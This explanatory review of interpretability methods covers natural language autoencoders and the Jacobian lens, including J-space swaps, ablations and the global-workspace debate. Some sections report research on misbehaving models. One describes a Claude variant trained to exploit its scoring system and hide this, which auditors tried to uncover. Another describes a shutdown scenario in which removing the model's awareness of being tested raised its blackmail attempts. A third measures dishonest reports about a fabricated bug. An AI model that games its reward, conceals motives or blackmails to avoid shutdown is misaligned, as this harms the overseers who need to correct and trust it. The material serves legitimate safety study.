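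After 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, Bazzani and Mossing trained for another 50 with an extra reward for accuracy. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the verbaliser's claims with the text and with likely continuations. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added by steering, but they found no other meaningful loss. Using the extra reward from the start worked badly, because the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague. The judge can check only claims about the text and its continuation, so the reward does not directly encourage accuracy about the model's internal processing.

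### Use in audits

Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor had to find the common motive behind the model's odd behaviours. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

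The result also depended on the layer. An NLA that read vectors from just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, while NLAs that read from two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the reason for them. Bazzani and Mossing avoid choosing a layer by giving the verbaliser vectors from 28 layers at once. This version was better than the standard one at detecting concepts added in an early layer, and did about as well or better on their other tests.

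The computation required is another obstacle. The verbaliser for a large Claude model writes about 500 tokens for every vector, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that an auditor can skip most positions. They ranked positions by their place in the chat's structure, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or to the markers before the reply. On three of four datasets, describing only the top 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing them all.

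More training doesn't always make an NLA more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written. Scores on finding secret words kept rising for most of the training.

Neither longer training nor any of their changes to the method had much effect on the results of one test. The task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which requires predicting what the model would have answered without the hint. In a separate study, Karvonen and colleagues had similarly found that NLAs and other tools that read vectors were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest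 that the vectors may contain little information about what the model would do with a different prompt.

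## The Jacobian lens and the words a model is ready to say (2026)

Natural language autoencoders need two extra language models, and many of the claims in their descriptions are unsupported. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes much less compute, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the logit lens, it turns a middle-layer vector into a ranked list of single tokens, but it first multiplies the vector by a matrix that describes how the later layers respond, on average, to small changes at that layer.

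### From small changes to a list of words

A change to one entry of $h_{\ell,t}$, the vector after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, passes through the remaining layers to the final vector at that position and, through attention, to the final vectors at later positions. If the change is small enough, its effects are proportional to its size, and the Jacobian is the d × d matrix of these ratios. For example, if the matrix has a 3 in row 2 and column 5, adding 0.01 to the fifth entry of $h_{\ell,t}$ adds about 0.03 to the second entry of the final vector.

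Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The average covers 1,000 text excerpts of 128 tokens, every position $t$ in each excerpt, and the final vectors at that position and all later ones. The scores are then

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\, \text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

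If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is exactly the logit lens.

The difference matters when the middle layers use other directions than the output layer. In an earlier example, a network rotated its vectors by 90 degrees, so that the vector (2, 1), which predicts Paris, appeared as (−1, 2) and the logit lens put Paris last. If the later layers rotate everything back, then

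$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the Jacobian lens gives Paris its correct probability of 0.88. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the matrix leads to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.)

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a vector's general effect on what the model says with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose strengthening a "spider" direction always raises the logit of "spider" by 1, and raises the logit of "8" by 5 when the text asks about legs. The lens averages over contexts, so if one context in a hundred asks about legs, the average effect on "8" is 0.05 and the lens shows "spider". Gurnee and colleagues therefore interpret the top tokens as words the model is disposed to say, now or later,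 across many contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens gave an answer too early on a question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was Mars. Through successive layers, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. (They number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.) In early layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text.

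On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens ranked those steps higher than both other lenses did, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions. Averaging its matrix over only 10 excerpts was enough to beat the other two. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is acceptable if the aim is to find the intermediate steps. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that fitting the lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, but this is done only once per model.

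### The J-space

Each token has its own direction at each layer, namely its row of $W_U J_\ell$. In the rotation example, these rows are (−1, 2) for Paris, (−1, 1) for Lyon and (0, −1) for banana. For a model with RMSNorm, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score of token $w$ as

$$\frac{(J_\ell^{\top} \Gamma^{\top} u_w) \cdot h_\ell}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)},$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row of $W_U$, $\Gamma$ contains the normalisation's learned constants and $r$ is the size that it divides by. Since $r$ is the same for all tokens, the ranking depends only on the dot products.

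There are far more tokens than dimensions, so almost any vector is some combination of token directions. To get a more selective definition, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time and no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all sums

$$\sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

where $v_w$ is the direction for token $w$ and k is usually at most 25. A vector's J-space part is the nearest such sum, and the rest is the difference. With k = 1 in the example, (−2, 4) lies in the J-space because it is twice the Paris direction. The vector (3, 0) has no positive dot product with any of the three directions, so its J-space part is zero.

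To estimate how many directions are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding directions until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median was about 25. Together, these directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained, so the J-space leaves out most of what a vector contains. Many of the sparse autoencoder features outside it concerned syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

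The 25 directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, though. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were among the lens's top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer, and only one or two were in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared once it had read the first few, including those it hadn't reached yet. The directions seem to represent the category together rather than each item separately.

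### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes came close. Other layers gave "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". In the last few layers, the top token was "edly", which the model was about to write. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

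Such words almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention the concept. Mentioning it without any instruction to think about it was enough to make them appear on most trials, and asking the model to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept made hardly any difference, but the words appeared less often when the prompt described the concept as irrelevant to the task. So instructions have some influence over these directions, but priming explains much of the citrus result.

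### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses the directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the vector's coordinates along two of them and left the rest of the vector alone. Suppose the directions for "soccer" and "rugby" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the vector has a coordinate of 5 along the first and 1 along the second. After the swap, the coordinates are 1 and 5. (When the directions overlap, a least-squares fit supplies the coordinates.)

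Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer" when asked to think of a sport and then name it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's representation of soccer for that of rugby at every position, it answered "Rugby". They repeated the test with 14 categories and counted a swap as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. Swaps using lens directions succeeded 88% of the time.

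Some of this success is built in, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. A better test starts from concept vectors found without the lens. The researchers took the vector just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 lens directions, and a remainder.

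| Vectors used for the swap | Share of the concept vector's variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | – | 88% |
| J-space part | 6–7% | 59% |
| The rest | about 93% | 5% |

The remaining 5% fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, which stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

However, they had rescaled all these changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25). The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part has much more effect for its size, but not how much it contributes at its original size.

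### Unspoken intermediate steps

Reasoning is a harder test because the lens's definition doesn't refer to steps that the model never writes down. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens read "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that matched the new concept became the most likely output 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. This evidence is broader than the single Dallas, Texas and Austin example, and the method needed no trained dictionary of features.

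Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has the answer. If the first swap had worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps would have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also averaged vectors from prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways, again without using the lens. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part of these averages produced the matching answer 61% of the time, and swapping the rest produced it 28% of the time. The second figure fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept's lens coordinates fixed, so most of the second effect also passes through the J-space.

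If many parts of the model read the same direction, a single swap should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for questions about countries and 0 of 48 for questions about numbers.

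Swaps tended to fail where the original concept's direction had been weak. The lens displayed "nine" and "seven" during the mental arithmetic, but swapping number words didn't redirect the answers in this case. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the lens only roughly matches.

### What the model can do without these directions

A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish and other languages, and the researchers swapped the language's name for another, such as "French". After that swap, the model said a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Before the swap, "Spanish" was about equally visible in the lens in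 all these tasks.

In other cases, such as the character count that models use to break lines, the information appeared only when a question required it. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a passage with a fixed line width, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked which letter that number starts with, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model evidently has the count in one form for breaking lines and puts it into words only when a task requires it.

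Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens to avoid simply deleting the answer. Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well as before on some tasks, but on others it did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did without ablation.

| Little or no loss | Worse than Haiku 4.5 |
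|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Trivia questions |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Summarising |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies, decoding ciphers, writing sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive the ablation automatic and the others flexible. The table fits at least as well with a division between tasks that ask the model to select a label, an option or a piece of the given text, which are all on the left, and tasks that require words of its own, which are on the right. Trivia questions are on the right even though they often need only a single recalled fact. The ablation spared only the likely next tokens, so it may have harmed the tasks on the right partly by deleting words that the model was going to write a few tokens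 later. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero even though the answer comes immediately. Performance on maths problems also fell less when the model wrote out its working, which makes sense if the ablation mainly damages steps that the model would otherwise have to keep in its vectors.

### Removing the idea of a test

The same method gives causal evidence about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 tokens like "fake" and "fictional", explicit statements that the scenario was a test fell from 71%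 of responses to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

The first change partly follows from the method, because the removed directions promote such words. The second is better evidence that recognising the scenario as artificial had affected the model's behaviour. The model still declined in 93% of cases, often on ethical grounds, so this recognition was not its only reason for declining.

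### Three regions of depth

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the lens directions play this role only in part of the network, from about layer 38 to layer 92.

| Depth | What the lens shows | Their name for the region |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 38% | Mostly noise | Sensory |
| About 38% to 92% | Topics, intermediate steps and plans, which often persist over several tokens | Workspace |
| After about 92% | The next token | Motor |

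Several measurements change near these boundaries. At about layer 38, for example, the scores start to concentrate on a few tokens, and the top token starts to recur at neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the top token's agreement with the model's next token rises steeply. The boundaries are less sharp in some models.

All these measurements depend on the lens, so the noise in early layers could mean the lens fails there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for the first boundary in another way. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the vector moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. With an even mixture, the country it ended up near varied from sentence to sentence.

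This shows that something changes at that depth whichever lens one uses, but not that the change is specific to the J-space, because the part of the vector outside the J-space also switched abruptly, though slightly less so and a little later. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the model could hold information in early layers that it could put into words but that the lens can't read.

### Is this a global workspace?

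The name "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which can hold only a little at a time and makes its contents available to all the processes.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role. The model can report its contents, adjust them when instructed, reason with them and use them for many different purposes, while routine processing goes on without them. The researchers limit their claim to how the model uses this information and take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

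They support the claim that many components share this format with two measurements of the weights. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some amplification would be expected from the definition alone, because the lens picks out directions with large effects later in the model. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Ostrow and colleagues later found that the lens does favor directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts.

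In the other measurement, Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that copied lens directions between positions most strongly and faithfully. They added a concept to the user's message and asked the model what it detected. Switching off these heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads had no such effect. Switching off the selected heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, so it hadn't simply broken the model.

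They also predicted that if silent reasoning uses the directions of words the model might say, teaching it what to say when interrupted should change its uninterrupted behavior. To test this, they took unfinished tasks, added a request to pause and reflect, and trained Haiku 4.5 only on a reply that discussed the relevant ethical principles. In a later test, without any request to reflect, the model had to report on work that included a fabricated software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

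Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Two of the experts, Dehaene and Naccache, are neuroscientists who worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux to develop the version of the theory that inspired the study. In their reply, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the result a landmark. They hold that being conscious of something means having it available in this way, so they give the same evidence more weight than Gurnee and colleagues do. They consider their first criterion for machine consciousness, global availability, to be met, and see early signs of the second, self-monitoring. But they urge caution about comparisons with the human mind, partly because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events.

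Dehaene and Naccache's main objection to the first draft was that it hadn't demonstrated "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace that researchers observe in brains. The later experiment with mixed countries partly answers this objection. Dehaene and Naccache had also predicted that two contents should compete for space. Gurnee and colleagues found that two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, shared tokens about as often as chance would predict. A concept and a calculation rarely did, and the calculated answer appeared in 72% of trials instead of 95%. These results show some competition, but Dehaene and Naccache say it remains unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

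A transformer also lacks the feedback loops that keep information active in the brain, because within one run information only moves forward through the layers. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth might partly replace these loops, and that writing a token and reading it back is another kind of loop. Gurnee and colleagues make the same two points, and add that they found no clearly separate modules for a workspace to connect. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and can't predict which tasks will need it.

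The swaps and the attention heads are good evidence that different computations share a format close to the vocabulary. The comparison with the brain also depends on other features, several of which are missing or only partly present. A shared format might also arise simply because a model that writes tokens must eventually turn everything into tokens, an explanation that Gurnee and colleagues consider.

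### Tests and revisions on open models

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for his commentary. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes into the average on another open model, Qwen3-8B.

The researchers measured how strongly a change at one position affects the final vector at another, using the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these pairs, the two positions were the same or close together, so the matrix largely reflects effects on the next few tokens. Other strong pairs involved a few special positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

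Squaring exaggerates this concentration. If one pair has an effect of 10 and nine others each have an effect of 1, the first accounts for 92% of the squared total but 53% of the unsquared total. The lens averages the matrices without squaring them.

Yan and colleagues then built lenses from selected pairs and tested them on six kinds of task. They counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens.

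| Pairs in the average | Mean over six tasks | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Dropping the weaker pairs helped on average but not on two-step questions. For those, pairs of different positions did as well as the full average, which suggests the useful part of the matrix is the effect on later tokens. The count rises when a concept appears in many places, so a higher count isn't necessarily a more accurate reading. Yan and colleagues tested only reading, not interventions, and describe the work as in progress.

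They also worked out when the averaged Jacobian is the best linear predictor of later final vectors. Let $f$ be the function that turns a middle vector $h$ into the average of those final vectors. If $h$ follows a normal distribution, a result by Charles Stein implies that

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\, \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right side is the slope that ordinary least-squares regression would find. Take $f(x) = x^3$ for a single number $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1. If $x$ is normally distributed, the derivative $3x^2$ averages 3, and the regression slope is also 3. If $x$ is always close to either 1 or −1, the derivative still averages about 3, but the regression line through the two groups of points has a slope of about 1.

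So a lens built from derivatives and a lens fitted to outputs would agree in an ideal case. They differ partly because real vectors aren't normally distributed, and partly because the final vectors also depend on the text at other positions, which the derivation leaves out. A regression can pick up those associations, while a derivative holds the other positions fixed. On Qwen3-8B, the errors from curved functions and non-normal vectors were largest in the layers farthest from the output. Yan and colleagues suggest that these errors explain why the early layers are unreadable. If they are right, the boundary at layer 38 may partly reflect the method.

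Other groups have changed how the matrix is calculated. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which keeps one matrix per layer but estimates it by a different method. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, compares the Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5 with the R-Lens of Blank and colleagues, which uses the same data but traces the derivatives back through the network differently. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares predicted and measured readouts in small artificial systems, where one can vary the size and consistency of a variable's effects.

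### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has directions only for single tokens, so in the shutdown scenario it could show "black" but not "blackmail". Like other token lists, its readout doesn't show how the words relate.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, Claude wrote short passages for each of about 12,700 common words, each ending just before the word would appear. If $\mu_w$ is the average vector at the end of the passages for word $w$, $\mu$ is the average for all words and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vectors, the word's direction is

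$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu_w - \mu).$$

Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot, and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable. Stein's result motivates this too, since it relates differences between averages to average derivatives.

On two-step questions, the Jacobian lens got much worse at reading and swapping intermediate concepts as their length grew from one token to four, while the template lens performed about equally well at each length. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "German" after the template lens was used to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven. The same swap failed with the directions for the first tokens of their names. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes gives the final answer too early. A few words also appear in its readouts on many kinds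 of text where they have no obvious relevance.

The oracle lens produces whole phrases. One trained model proposes a short list of phrases for a vector, and a second turns each phrase into a direction. The weighted sum of these directions should come as close to the vector as possible. In the shutdown scenario, the phrases for Haiku 4.5 at an unremarkable word in the executive's email included "personal leverage over him".

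This resembles a natural language autoencoder, but only the first model is trained, and the rebuilt vector has to be a sum of the phrases' directions. Gurnee and colleagues expect these differences to reduce invented details, but they haven't shown this. The phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight.
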